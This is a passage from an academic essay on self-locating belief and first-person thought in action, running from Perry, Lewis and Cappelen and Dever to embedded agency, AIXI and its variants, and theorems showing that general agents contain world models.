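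Perry called beliefs about who, where or when one is "locating beliefs", and philosophers now usually call them self-locating. He argued that no other way of referring to him could replace the "I" in his belief "I am making a mess". The belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". The same goes for "the man in the green coat" and every other description of him. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. Perry concluded that "I" was an essential indexical, and in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) he still held that essential indexicals exist in his original sense.

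Even someone who knew every fact about the world could lack what the shopper lacked. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world, and so know exactly which possible world they live in, but neither knows which of the two gods he is. Suppose a tree is about to fall on one of them. Both know which god it will hit and that he will escape if he steps to the left, but neither knows whether to step to the left himself. More facts of the same sort can't help, because the gods already have them all. By contrast, if someone doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star, an astronomer can tell him. Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, treat it as an important difference that objective information can clear up a confusion about names but cannot by itself tell anyone who he is.

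The gods have inclusion, because each belongs to the world they know. They lack identification, and the usual conclusion is that this would keep them from acting. If so, an agent with only the impersonal view would do nothing, however much it knew.

The examples don't establish that every action needs a first-person thought. Perry was already acting when he pushed his cart through the supermarket, turned corners and pursued somebody. A first-person thought made him stop, but other actions might not need one.

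### François ducks

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attacked the usual conclusion in their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and extended the attack in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017). Their main example is a man called François, who is about to be shot and ducks under a table. Most people would explain this by saying that he thinks "I am about to be shot" and wants not to be. Cappelen and Dever's explanation uses only his name:

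- François believes that François is about to be shot.
- He wants François not to be shot.
- He believes that if François ducks under the table, François will not be shot.
- So François ducks under the table.

A bystander, Anais, might have the same beliefs and desire as François. Cappelen and Dever use what they call the action inventory model to explain why she runs for help instead of ducking. Every agent has an inventory of actions it can perform. It forms intentions about all sorts of events, and it acts when it notices that an intention matches an action in its inventory. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's, so the intention that François duck leads him to duck but has no effect in her. On this model, François does not need a thought about which person he is in order to act.

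They offer the model as a proof of concept and don't claim that people work this way. The view they oppose is that every possible action involves a first-person thought, so one possible exception would refute it.

Cappelen and Dever deny that François must keep track of where he is to get himself under the table. They consider the assumption that he must a fallacy, which they call overrepresentation. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation changes at a constant rate. He needs no beliefs about tangents to do this, only something in his body that responds to the right quantity. In the same way, an agent's success may depend on where it is without the agent having any thought about where it is.

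Cappelen and Dever, in *Acting Without Me*, add the example of corporations. Apple announces a new phone because it wants more market share and believes the announcement will help. It has no body to keep track of and no clear location, and it could have a policy of never recording information about Apple. Its employees do think in the first person, but their thoughts are not the company's. A board could vote unanimously for a price cut that every member opposes, if each expects the others to vote against whatever he or she supports. The example makes it plausible that one can explain what a company does without mentioning an "I". It is weaker evidence that an agent could manage with no first-person thought at any level, because a company acts through people who have such thoughts.

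### Bermúdez's argument and the replies to it

José Luis Bermúdez set out to prove that impersonal explanations of action always leave something out. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Understanding 'I'*, a review of his book of that name, give his premises, which amount to this:

1. An explanation of an action is incomplete if someone could have every belief and desire it mentions and still not act.
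2. Someone who has every belief and desire in an impersonal explanation will not act if she believes that she is not the person it refers to.
3. It is always possible to have all those beliefs and desires and also to believe that one is not that person.

Suppose a blow to the head has convinced François that he is Marcel. He sees the gunman aim at François, wants François to live, and knows that ducking would save François. He doesn't duck, though he might shout a warning.

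Cappelen and Dever reply that Bermúdez asks too much of an explanation. If Alex wants water and sees some in a glass, this explains why she picks up the glass, even though she would not have done so if she had been tied to her chair or had believed that lifting it would cause everyone on earth to be tortured. Nobody infers that a complete explanation must mention her beliefs about torture. Explanations assume normal conditions, and Cappelen and Dever think a man who has forgotten his own identity is not in normal conditions.

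This reply works for François but not so well for another of Bermúdez's examples. He asked why someone would go to collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to him that he might have won. Cappelen and Dever answer that Alex can lift a glass without ever having considered whether this would cause torture, and that people likewise use their limbs without considering whose they are. That is true of limbs, but no built-in mechanism sends the holder of ticket 318 to the front of the hall when he hears "ticket 318 has won", so he has to realise that he is the winner.

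Bermúdez's second premise also assumes that an impersonal explanation always refers to the agent. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, a father, Herman, sees that his daughter Nora is in danger, wants her not to be hurt, believes she will be safe if the door is closed, and closes it. None of these thoughts is about Herman. They are about Nora, and he rightly does not take himself to be her. Morgan's *Temporal indexicals are essential* calls a desire like Herman's "worldly", meaning that what he wants does not involve himself.

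A defender of Bermúdez could say that Herman must also form the desire that he himself close the door. Morgan answers that people often select a means without forming any desire about it. You make a fist by twitching muscles in your arm, but you needn't want to twitch them. Closing a door might work the same way, and Morgan finds no argument from Bermúdez against this.

A proposal by Ruth Millikan challenges the third premise. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan (1990) denied that the relations an agent must take into account when it acts are in general those between an indexical and its referent. She suggested that each of us has an inner name for herself, which philosophers write as "@RM" in Millikan's case. It differs from other names only in being active. If the thought "@RM runs" is among her desires, her legs start to move. She says this name aloud as "I", but the name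 itself isn't an indexical, because it refers to her as "Paris" refers to Paris, and not because she is the one using it.

Morgan uses the proposal against Bermúdez. If François ducks because of a desire that contains his active name, he can't have that desire while believing that it concerns someone else, because he would have to believe that he is not himself. So there could be an impersonal explanation that Bermúdez's argument does not rule out. Morgan claims only that Bermúdez has not shown Millikan to be wrong.

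Whether "@RM" is an indexical matters a good deal to the philosophy of language, but it matters less here. An agent with an active name already has something in its head that marks one individual as the one whose movements it directly controls, and on the model that Evans took from "here", this is a form of identification. Millikan's proposal therefore describes one way an agent could have identification, rather than an example of an agent that acts without it.

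### Why "now" is harder to replace than "I"

Morgan thinks that Bermúdez's argument succeeds when applied to times. If I want to be at a meeting at three o'clock but do not believe that it is now three, I won't set off. An inner name could not replace "now" in the way that "@RM" might replace "I". An active name works because its owner has a lasting disposition to move when it appears in a desire. A name for three o'clock on one particular afternoon would be useful only once, so no lasting disposition could form around it. A reusable inner "now" would refer to a different time each time it was used, which would make it an indexical.

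Habit could not take over either. It may when someone closes a door, because the movements are much the same each time and the body can learn them, but each moment occurs only once. Morgan also considers someone who wants to go to a meeting but doesn't care when. Such a person must still set off at some time, and anyone who had only desires like that would do badly, because most things worth doing are worth doing only at certain times.

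Nagel treated "I am Piper" and "it is now July" as parallel premises. If Morgan is right, they differ in what can replace them. An agent is the same agent throughout its life, so something fixed can replace "I". But the time keeps changing, so the agent needs something that changes with it. A simple machine can use a clock, provided that it uses the clock's reading to decide when to start. With only a dated list of everything that happens in history, it would never start.

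### The same beliefs, different actions

Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre both object to the action inventory model. In Ninan's example, which Cappelen and Dever discuss, a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both hikers know which of them the bear is attacking, and they have the same desires, but the victim curls up in a ball while his companion runs away. On the action inventory model, the victim curls up because only he can perform the action *the victim curls up*. Ninan points out that both hikers can also perform the ordinary action of curling up, and the model does not explain why only one of them does.

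Cappelen and Dever reply that no theory can predict actions under every description. Two people with the same beliefs and desires may do something that is dangerous for one and safe for the other. They claim only that people with the same beliefs, desires and available actions will do the same things under a full description, which includes who does them. This position is consistent, but it gives up an explanation people ordinarily expect. We want to know why this hiker curled up, and "he was the only one who could perform the victim's curling up" seems to restate the question.

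In Torre's case, both agents can perform the same action. David's trousers catch fire while Susan is standing nearby. Without knowing it, Susan has a wireless link to the part of David's brain that controls his movements, so the action *David stops, drops and rolls* is available to both of them. David rolls, but Susan goes for the fire extinguisher. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* explains, Torre concludes that having an action available isn't enough for someone to act, and that the agent must also believe, in the first person, that the action is one of its own.

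Cappelen and Dever accept that Torre's case is possible but reject his conclusion, because people sometimes do what they do not believe they can do. An ultramarathon runner may be certain that she can't finish, keep running because she wants to finish, and finish. So David might roll on the ground without believing he can. Then he and Susan would not differ in this belief either, but they would still act differently. Cappelen and Dever suspect that habit explains the difference. Babies flail, happen on movements that bring a reward, and become disposed to repeat them. David has spent his life moving David's body, while Susan has never used her link to it.

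This is a sensible answer. Cappelen and Dever still deny that David needs a special kind of belief, but they concede that explaining his action requires a connection, built up over years, between his thoughts and one particular body. An agent with the same impersonal picture but no such connection would be in Susan's position with respect to every body, including its own.

### A machine wired to one body

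Cappelen and Dever also describe a robot called Robbie, which has motors, a stock of programmed movements, cameras, microphones and a satellite receiver. It uses its sensors and receiver to build a map with its origin at the centre of the earth. The map represents Robbie, labelled R, in the same way as every other object. To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R, moves R towards it, brings an arm into contact with the book and carries the book to the table. The designers then add some target maps, and whenever Robbie's own map comes close enough to matching one, Robbie acts to make the rest match. Cappelen and Dever maintain that Robbie now acts on its own account and that it in no sense knows which object it is.

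Robbie is a better example than Apple because it is realistic and, once it has been built, no person with first-person thoughts takes part in its movements. The map represents R like any other object, but the program gives R a special role. It measures distances from R and sends the resulting commands to the motors that move R. Suppose an engineer accidentally swaps the labels of two identical robots. Robbie will then plan a path from the other robot's position, send the commands to its own wheels and drive into a wall. This is a mistake about which robot it is, even if we don't credit Robbie with any thoughts about that.

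Ninan's objection also has a practical counterpart. A motor receives a command such as "close the gripper", not "Robbie closes the gripper". Suppose a factory installs the same program, with the same map and goals, in Robbie and its twin. Both work out that Robbie should close its gripper. For only Robbie's gripper to close, something has to turn this conclusion into a motor command in Robbie but not in the twin. Each machine could do this by comparing its own stored serial number with the label of the robot that is supposed to act. Lewis's gods have what the two robots share, but they lack anything that corresponds to the serial number.

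With the right wiring, an agent can sometimes act without even a serial number for itself. A program might control forty robot arms and address each by its number. If it concludes that arm 12 should lift a crate, it sends the command to arm 12, which moves because someone connected the cables correctly. Such a program may have no representation of itself at all, like some formal models of agents. Cappelen and Dever are therefore right that a thing can act without a first-person thought. They also warn that if "first-personal" just means "whatever brings about action", the claim that action needs something first-personal is true but empty.

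Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, explains what is distinctive about the first person without relying on that definition. He imagines a creature that lives on a line and catches food by shooting out its tongue when the food is a metre away. To predict when it will strike, an observer would normally need to know two positions, the creature's and the food's. The creature itself needs only the distance to the food, which it could get from the time an echo takes to return. Prosser calls its representation of this distance "first-person redundant", because the creature would gain nothing useful by also representing itself. Similarly, when you reach for a cup, you need to see that it is near and to the left, but you don't have to compare its position with your own.

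Prosser argues that humans could not act without representations like "to the left", which leave out the person who has them. Suppose Sara knew where a cup was only in the form "the cup is to Sara's left". She would be in the same position as anyone else who wanted Sara to pick it up, and would have to find some way of making Sara do it. For this she would need to know how she herself stood in relation to Sara. If she knew this too only in the form "Sara stands in such and such a relation to Sara", she would need another piece of knowledge of the same kind, and so on without end. To act, she must at some point have a representation that leaves her out.

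Prosser leaves open whether a god could act simply by specifying how the world should be. His argument is persuasive for agents that move a body, but it requires little of them. The creature on the line needs only a source of information about its own position and nobody else's, and a tongue that responds to that information, so it can act without a concept of itself or the word "I".

### A god who cannot find herself

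In *The Essential Non-Indexical*, Salje (2019) accepts that first-person thought matters to action but believes that the long argument about it has led philosophers to neglect the other ways we think of ourselves. She adds a third god to Lewis's two. This god can think of herself as "I" and knows everything else, except that she cannot entertain any thought of the form "I am that one". Salje compares this god's difficulty to ours with "Caesar is a prime number", where we know all the words but can't see what it would take for the sentence to be true.

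Suppose that Ines Duarte, the nurse with the rota, were this god. She would know that I. Duarte has nine night shifts in a row, what Duarte had for breakfast and what Duarte's colleagues think of her. She would also know that she herself was hungry and had her legs crossed. But she could never connect what she knew about Duarte with what she knew about herself. She would still have inclusion, because her picture of the world would contain her. Salje distinguishes a fourth god, who can think of herself only as "I". That god would have only the first-person view of herself, and would be at least as badly off as the third.

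Salje uses the idea of immunity to error through misidentification, Sydney Shoemaker's term, to work out which beliefs God number three must do without. Suppose I notice that I am bored. I may be wrong in other ways, but I can't have learned in this way that *someone* is bored and be mistaken only about who it is. Suppose instead that my therapist tells me I am bored, and I believe her, but she has been reading from another client's file. She had good grounds for thinking that someone was bored, and my only mistake was to think it was me. The same belief is therefore immune to this kind of error when I form it by introspection, but not when I take somebody's word for it.

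The difference arises because I can learn about only one person through introspection, so I never have to work out whom the information concerns. When I believe the therapist, I also rely on the thought that the client in the file is me, which can be false. Philosophers disagree about which other sources give immunity. The candidates are the sense of where one's limbs are, awareness of what one is doing, seeing where one is, and memory of one's own experiences. The list is short on any view, and it excludes testimony because people can tell me things about anyone.

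God number three can therefore form beliefs about herself when they come from a source on the list, but she can't form those that rest on an identity with justification. Some of these beliefs are unavailable to her only because of her anatomy. People learn the colour of their eyes from mirrors or from each other, but a creature could have eyes whose colour it saw from the inside. If God number three had such eyes, she could know their colour. Salje holds that other beliefs would remain unavailable whatever her anatomy, such as "I am prime minister". No extra sense organ could reveal this to its owner alone.

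Her argument for this starts with what it takes to know that something is a five-pound note. One must know that it has certain features and that things with those features count as five-pound notes. The features must be ones that other people could in principle detect, or nobody could use the notes as money. Someone whose senses had been locked on to a single note since birth might know its colour and texture in great detail, but could not tell that these were the features other people respond to. Salje argues that the same is true of being French, a plumber, a Buddhist or a woman. To apply such a category to myself with justification, I have to know my own features as others know them, and then recognise that the person who has them is me. God number three cannot justifiably apply these categories to himself, because he cannot recognise that the one who has the features is him.

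God number three might still acquire such a belief without justification. She might tick the box marked "W" on a passport form because of a gut feeling that she is a woman. Salje accepts that an unjustified belief can explain a single action just as well as a justified one. A man who has taken a drug and believes that a pink elephant is hunting him hides under the table because of this belief, but he comes out when the drug wears off. Salje follows Plato, who wrote in the *Meno* that true beliefs run away unless one ties them down by working out the reason for them. Raising a family, having a career and holding public office take years, and Salje concludes that God number three could not do these things because her beliefs about her place in society would not last.

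The weak point in this argument is the inference that an unjustified belief must be unstable. Prejudices can last a lifetime, and a god might be born with an unshakeable conviction that she is prime minister. If she happened to be right, she could govern steadily for years. But if she then lost an election, she could take the result only as news about the prime minister, not about herself, so she would go on trying to govern. Salje's conclusion still holds, but less because the god lacks a way to keep a belief about her position than because she lacks a way to change it when the facts change.

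### Acting on reports about oneself

Salje is concerned with the parts of life that people value most, but a being could have general intelligence without a career or a religion. It is not obvious that God number three would be any worse at ordinary tasks.

She would be good at many of them. She could walk, cook, repair a pump or play chess, because these depend on perceiving things from where she is and knowing how they work. She could even protect herself indirectly. If she knew that I. Duarte was allergic to penicillin and saw a penicillin tablet on its way to Duarte, she could throw it away, as Herman closes the door for Nora. She would only need to want Duarte not to be harmed. She would have more trouble if only Duarte could do what was needed. If Duarte had to give evidence in court, the god might want Duarte to go and try to telephone her. Being omniscient, she would know that the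 line was busy because Duarte was using it, but she would not know that she herself was Duarte.

Omniscience hides most of the effects of this disability, so suppose that Ines has it but knows only what an ordinary nurse would know. A colleague tells the ward that Duarte has been reading the scale on the new syringes one division too low. Ines believes her and is sorry for Duarte's patients. But she reads the next syringe exactly as before, because she does not connect Duarte with the person she knows as "I". She could not notice the mistake by introspection. She could discover it herself only by checking her readings against something else, and she cannot use the fact that somebody has already done so.

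The same would happen with exam results, complaints, medical tests and the rota itself. People learn much of what they know about their own reliability from records and from each other. An agent that cannot apply such information to itself can still improve by trial and error, but it cannot use anything others have found out about it. Such an agent would be at a disadvantage even if it were alone, because if it came across tracks in the snow, it could not conclude that it had made them and was walking in a circle.

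An engineer could partly fix this without giving Ines the thought she lacks. A device in her head could replace the name "Duarte" in any report with her inner "I", and she would then read the syringes correctly. Robbie uses its label in the same way, which shows that acting on a report about oneself does not always require an explicit thought of the form "I am that one". Ines's beliefs would still be open to error through misidentification, since the report might concern a different Duarte. She could not discover such an error, because she would first have to wonder whether the Duarte in the report was her.

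The device would also work only for descriptions that the engineer had thought of. Reports may refer to Ines as the tenant of flat 6, the last person to use the drugs cupboard, or whoever left a blue car across the gate. Perry was the shopper with the torn sack for a few minutes, and nobody could have prepared him for that description. An unlimited number of descriptions can turn out to fit an agent, so no list made in advance will cover them all. Cappelen and Dever remark that Apple could act on its own profits even if it had to learn them from the *Wall Street Journal*. This would work only if someone or something in the company took the "Apple" in the newspaper to be the company whose money it was spending.

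### What identification adds in each case

The two cases show that identification connects an agent's impersonal picture with the agent in two directions. In one direction, a conclusion about what somebody should do has to reach the right body. Lewis's gods have no such connection. Robbie's program makes one through its use of the label R, and for a program that addresses forty arms by number, the cables alone can make it. The requirement in this direction is weak, because whatever connects thought with movement need not be a thought, and a designer or a long habit can provide it.

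In the other direction, a fact about somebody in the picture has to reach the beliefs that guide what the agent does. God number three lacks this connection, and cables are a poorer substitute for it because nobody can foresee the descriptions under which the facts will arrive. An agent can do without the ability to recognise itself under a new description if it works in a narrow field, has a fixed label and needs little news about itself. But if it is to learn from records and reports in many fields, it needs either this ability or somebody else to do the recognising.

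## Whether a planner must include itself in its model of the world

Lewis's gods and Salje's god number three cannot find themselves in their picture of the world, but the picture does contain them. Planning may not require a picture that contains the planner. A planner has to work out what will happen if it takes each possible action, and chess players do this without thinking about their own brains. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI as a formal standard for general intelligence. It is the best-known mathematical ideal of a planner, and none of the worlds it considers includes AIXI itself.

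### How AIXI chooses

On each turn, AIXI performs an action *a*, and its environment sends back an observation *o* and a numerical reward *r*. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as it can between the present turn, *k*, and the last turn, *m*. It doesn't know what its environment is like. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter assumed only that the environment follows rules, possibly involving chance, that a computer could calculate.

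Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give AIXI's rule in one line, which is easier to read as two:

*w(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ*

*aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × w(o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | a₁…aₘ)*

U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q is a possible environment that takes in AIXI's actions and prints the resulting observations and rewards. Its length in bits is ℓ(q). To calculate w for a series of actions and results, AIXI adds up the weights of all the programs that would print those results in response to those actions. Simple explanations are favoured because a program's weight halves with every extra bit, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. AIXI learns because programs that would have printed something other than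 what it has observed drop out of the sum.

The formula for aₖ is easiest to read from the right. It multiplies the total reward in one possible future by that future's weight. Each Σ adds up over what the environment might send back on a turn, and each max picks the best action for a turn, given everything AIXI will have observed by then. The arg max returns the present action that leads to the highest total. Suppose two turns remain. On the first, AIXI can open one of two boxes or do nothing, and on the second it bets on which box holds a prize worth 1. Opening a box earns no reward, but it raises the value of the best bet from ½ to 1, so AIXI opens one.

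AIXI's actions enter this calculation only as inputs to q. No program in the sum computes them, so in every environment AIXI considers, its choices come from outside the environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare such an agent to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. They call such agents dualistic.

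AIXI also could not be one of the environments on its own list, because they are all programs that a computer could run, and no computer could carry out AIXI's rule. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) still described AIXI as limit computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, in which case the guesses may never settle. A version that accepts slightly less than the maximum reward is limit computable, but it is still not one of the programs it considers.

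AIXI therefore lacks inclusion, and so also lacks identification and parity. Under some assumptions, it still does well in every computable environment. A planner that is outside the world it plans for does not need inclusion. But any machine we could build would be an embedded agent, like Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, who is made of the same parts as everything around her.

### What goes wrong inside the world

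Suppose engineers run a rough approximation of AIXI on a computer inside a robot's chassis, and the robot evaluates the option of dropping an anvil on that chassis. Its decision rule takes a maximum over actions at each later turn, which assumes that the robot will still be able to choose the best action then. The anvil would make that assumption false, but none of the environments the robot considers contains an event that changes how it chooses.

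Bensinger reports in *The Problem with AIXI* that Hutter suggested giving a human a button that controls the robot's reward. When the robot starts to lift the anvil, the human would lower its reward a little, and the robot would learn to leave anvils alone without understanding death. Bensinger objects that some dangers give no warning until it is too late. Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on AIXI, points out in *responses to all criticisms of aixi* that people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies, and survived. Pain taught them to avoid danger, as the button would teach the robot.

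Wyeth also argues that an agent like AIXI could discover the connection for itself. If engineers tamper harmlessly with its computer, it may notice that its arm does not do what it chose. It can then infer that the environment sometimes interferes with its actions, and that touching the box in the chassis can cause this. From this it could come to expect that crushing the box would permanently stop its choices from reaching its arm. A gamer who has never thought about neuroscience learns in much the same way not to step on the controller cable.

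Neither I nor the robot would need a theory of the self to learn this. But after learning it, the robot has a model that contains the box that in fact does its thinking, which is already a minimal form of inclusion by the definition used here. So Wyeth's reply shows that an agent can acquire inclusion by ordinary learning, and that it can keep anvils away from the box without recognising the box as itself.

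The reply is weakest for dangers that nobody survives. Any learner, human or not, may die of something it has never encountered. People reduce this risk by learning from what happened to others. A child who hears that bleach kills people, for example, keeps away from bleach. A robot can use the news that water destroyed another robot's computer only if its model includes its own computer as the same kind of thing. Otherwise its trainers have to foresee each such danger and punish the robot for approaching it.

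The approximation of AIXI makes a different mistake about changes to its program. Emmy can improve or damage the way she thinks, but the approximation calculates as though it will choose perfectly on every later turn, so it gives no weight to an offer to double its memory or a threat to halve it. Wyeth agrees that AIXI does not edit its own code, but replies that an optimal intelligence has nothing to improve. That is true of AIXI but not of any approximation. An approximation might learn from tampering that it makes more errors with less memory. Improvements would be harder for it to predict, because if it could work out exactly what a cleverer version of itself would do, it could already do it.

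The world may also contain copies of the agent. Suppose two robots with the same program and the same memories reach opposite, identical-looking ends of a narrow bridge at the same moment. Each can cross or wait. If their inputs are the same and no chance is involved, they will both cross or both wait. A planner that treats the other robot as part of its surroundings holds that robot's move fixed and considers crossing while the other waits, which cannot happen. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent in this situation should choose as if it controlled both robots, and philosophers disagree about that. Whatever the answer, the planner has made a factual mistake because it did not know that the other robot ran the same program.

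### The trouble with predicting one's own choice

The obvious remedy is to include the agent in its own model, but this creates a problem that AIXI doesn't have. Emmy plans by comparing what would happen if she did A with what would happen if she did B. If her model includes her, it may also predict that she will do B. The usual way to calculate the probability of an outcome given A is to divide the probability of both A and the outcome by the probability of A. If her model gives A a probability of zero, the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

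Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a worse problem with an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants only money. It knows its own program. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to take the ten, but if it searches for long enough it always takes the five. The argument goes as follows:

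1. Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".
2. If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the five.
3. The first half of P would then be true, because the agent would get 5. The second half would be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, and the agent would not take the ten.
4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
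5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can prove P.
6. So the agent proves P and takes the five.

The agent makes no logical error, but it goes wrong because it treats its own choice as a fact to be derived like any other, and then uses that fact to infer what the alternative would be worth.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An environment model predicts observations given any actions. An agent model predicts actions given any observations. A joint model takes no inputs and predicts the whole series of actions and observations that the agent and environment will actually produce together. Only the joint model treats the agent as part of a larger world, an idea the paper takes from work on embedded agency.

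They show with a small example that these models can differ enormously in size. A hidden coin lies heads or tails, and the agent gets an unreliable reading of it on each turn. It can toss the coin again or leave it alone. An agent could leave the coin alone for any number of turns and keep collecting readings, so a model that covers every possible series of actions needs infinitely many states to record the evidence. But the agent in the example never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, so the joint model doesn't have to cover longer runs and needs only five states.

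The joint model is enough for a spectator who wants to know what will happen, but not for a planner, because it doesn't predict the results of actions the agent never takes. Baltieri and colleagues represent such actions with a special symbol that means "no prediction", which appears just where Emmy's calculation gave 0/0. An agent that includes itself in its model must therefore be able to suppose that it does something other than what the model predicts. People do this easily when they take the ten dollars, but Demski and Garrabrant listed how to do it in general as an open problem.

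### An agent that predicts its own actions

A person deciding whether to join a gym can consider how often it would be best to go, or how often she is likely to go. AIXI plans in the first way, by working out the best action for each of its later turns. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called Self-AIXI that instead predicts what it is likely to do on those turns.

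Like AIXI, Self-AIXI has a weighted list of possible environments. It also has a weighted list of policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on everything that has happened so far. Each policy on the list is a guess about how Self-AIXI behaves, and the policies that correctly predict its actions gain weight. To choose its next action, Self-AIXI works out how much reward each possible action would bring if it afterwards behaved as the list predicts, and takes the best one. It therefore optimises only one step and doesn't need to search through every later choice, as AIXI does. Since the action it chooses is at least as good as the one the list predicted, the behaviour it observes in itself improves, and so do its predictions.

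Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. The proof requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be on the list, and it assumes a further condition that they thought plausible but did not prove. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) criticises such assumptions as unjustified and shows that they are unnecessary if the agent sometimes acts at random, though the result is then slightly weaker. In experiments with simplified versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI, Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

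An agent can predict its own actions without including itself in its model of the world. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Self-AIXI has a model of itself but does not consider itself part of the environment. Its list of policies is separate from its list of environments, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it treats the two as independent. Suppose Self-AIXI reads in a manual that a certain processor, which happens to be its own, makes errors when hot. This changes the weights of its environments, but only its own actions can change the weights of its policies. It has no hypothesis in which the processor in the manual produces its choices. Self-AIXI therefore lacks inclusion, because it models itself as a pattern of behaviour and not as a thing in the world.

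Wyeth and Hutter study a closer approach, joint AIXI, which looks for programs that explain actions and observations together, as a single series. They found that for some series of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns that an environment is only repeating its last action back to it, a pattern a person would see within a minute. Those series are too irregular for any program to produce, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. In environments without chance, a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to one removes the problem.

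Another variant, reflective AIXI, gives both the agent and the environments access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that themselves consult the oracle. The agent is then no more powerful than the environments on its list and can belong to one of them. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, though it still assumes unlimited computing power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same device to put Self-AIXI's own policy on its list. So an ideal planner can include itself without contradiction, and AIXI is excluded from its own worlds because of how Hutter defined it.

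### What the world-model theorem proves

All these agents have a model because somebody gave them one. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a machine might not need any, because "the world is its own best model". It could look, react and look again. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this cannot work for an agent that reaches a wide enough range of goals. They assumed the following:

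- The environment has finitely many states and offers at least two actions, and its laws do not change.
- From any state, some series of actions can lead to any other state.
- The agent sees the complete state of the environment.
- The agent always does the same thing when it has the same history and the same goal.
- For every goal of up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

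Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues showed that one can calculate an estimate of P just from what the agent does when given various goals, with an error of at most

*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).*

If P is 0.7 and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is off by no more than 0.07. Even a poor agent must encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals.

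The proof infers a probability from the agent's choices between bets, so the agent never has to state one. Suppose a robot's wheels grip on a ramp with some unknown probability. We give the robot a goal it can reach in either of two ways: in ten attempts at the ramp, succeed at most *r* times, or succeed more than *r* times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A good agent will bet on more than *r* successes when *r* is 0 and on at most *r* when *r* is 10, so it switches somewhere in between. If it first bets on at most *r* when *r* is 7, and it always picks the likelier side, the wheels must grip with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred attempts and a switch at 70, the range shrinks to between 0.69 and 0.70.

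Richens and colleagues also showed that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action are an exception, because such an agent can be optimal even though nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

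The theorem is about a model of the environment. The model recovered from the agent predicts what follows from a given state and action. As in AIXI, the action is an input, and the model does not predict which action the agent will take. The model can still cover the agent's body if the state includes it. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot has to find an engineer, and the robot's position is part of the state. The robot's policy must then encode how its position changes when it moves, but this is because whoever described the environment included the position in it. The theorem would apply equally to an agent that moves pieces on a screen and has no position.

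The theorem assumes that every state can lead to every other, which also rules out the anvil case, because no series of actions can return a wrecked robot to working order. The theorem therefore does not cover the worlds in which it is most dangerous for an agent to leave itself out of its model. It also does not show how an agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes one.

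### Two warehouse robots

A warehouse has two robots. Mapper plans its routes on a map that shows the shelves, the doors and its own position. Looker has no map or memory and turns each camera image directly into a command to its wheels.

Looker can follow an aisle, stop for people and drive to a charger that it can see. It could also deliver parcels along a fixed route if there were arrows on the floor. It fails when two junctions look the same and it has to turn left at one and right at the other, because the same image always produces the same command. It also fails when the right action depends on something out of sight, such as whether the short way round includes a slippery ramp. Looker needs new arrows for a new errand, such as going to shelf 40 and then shelf 12 before the loading door shuts, whereas Mapper can work out a route itself.

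These tasks require memory and a model of the warehouse, but they don't require Mapper to be on its map. A third robot could store every shelf's distance and direction from itself and update them all whenever it moved. Like Prosser's creature on a line, it would not need to represent itself, and it would find the same routes as Mapper.

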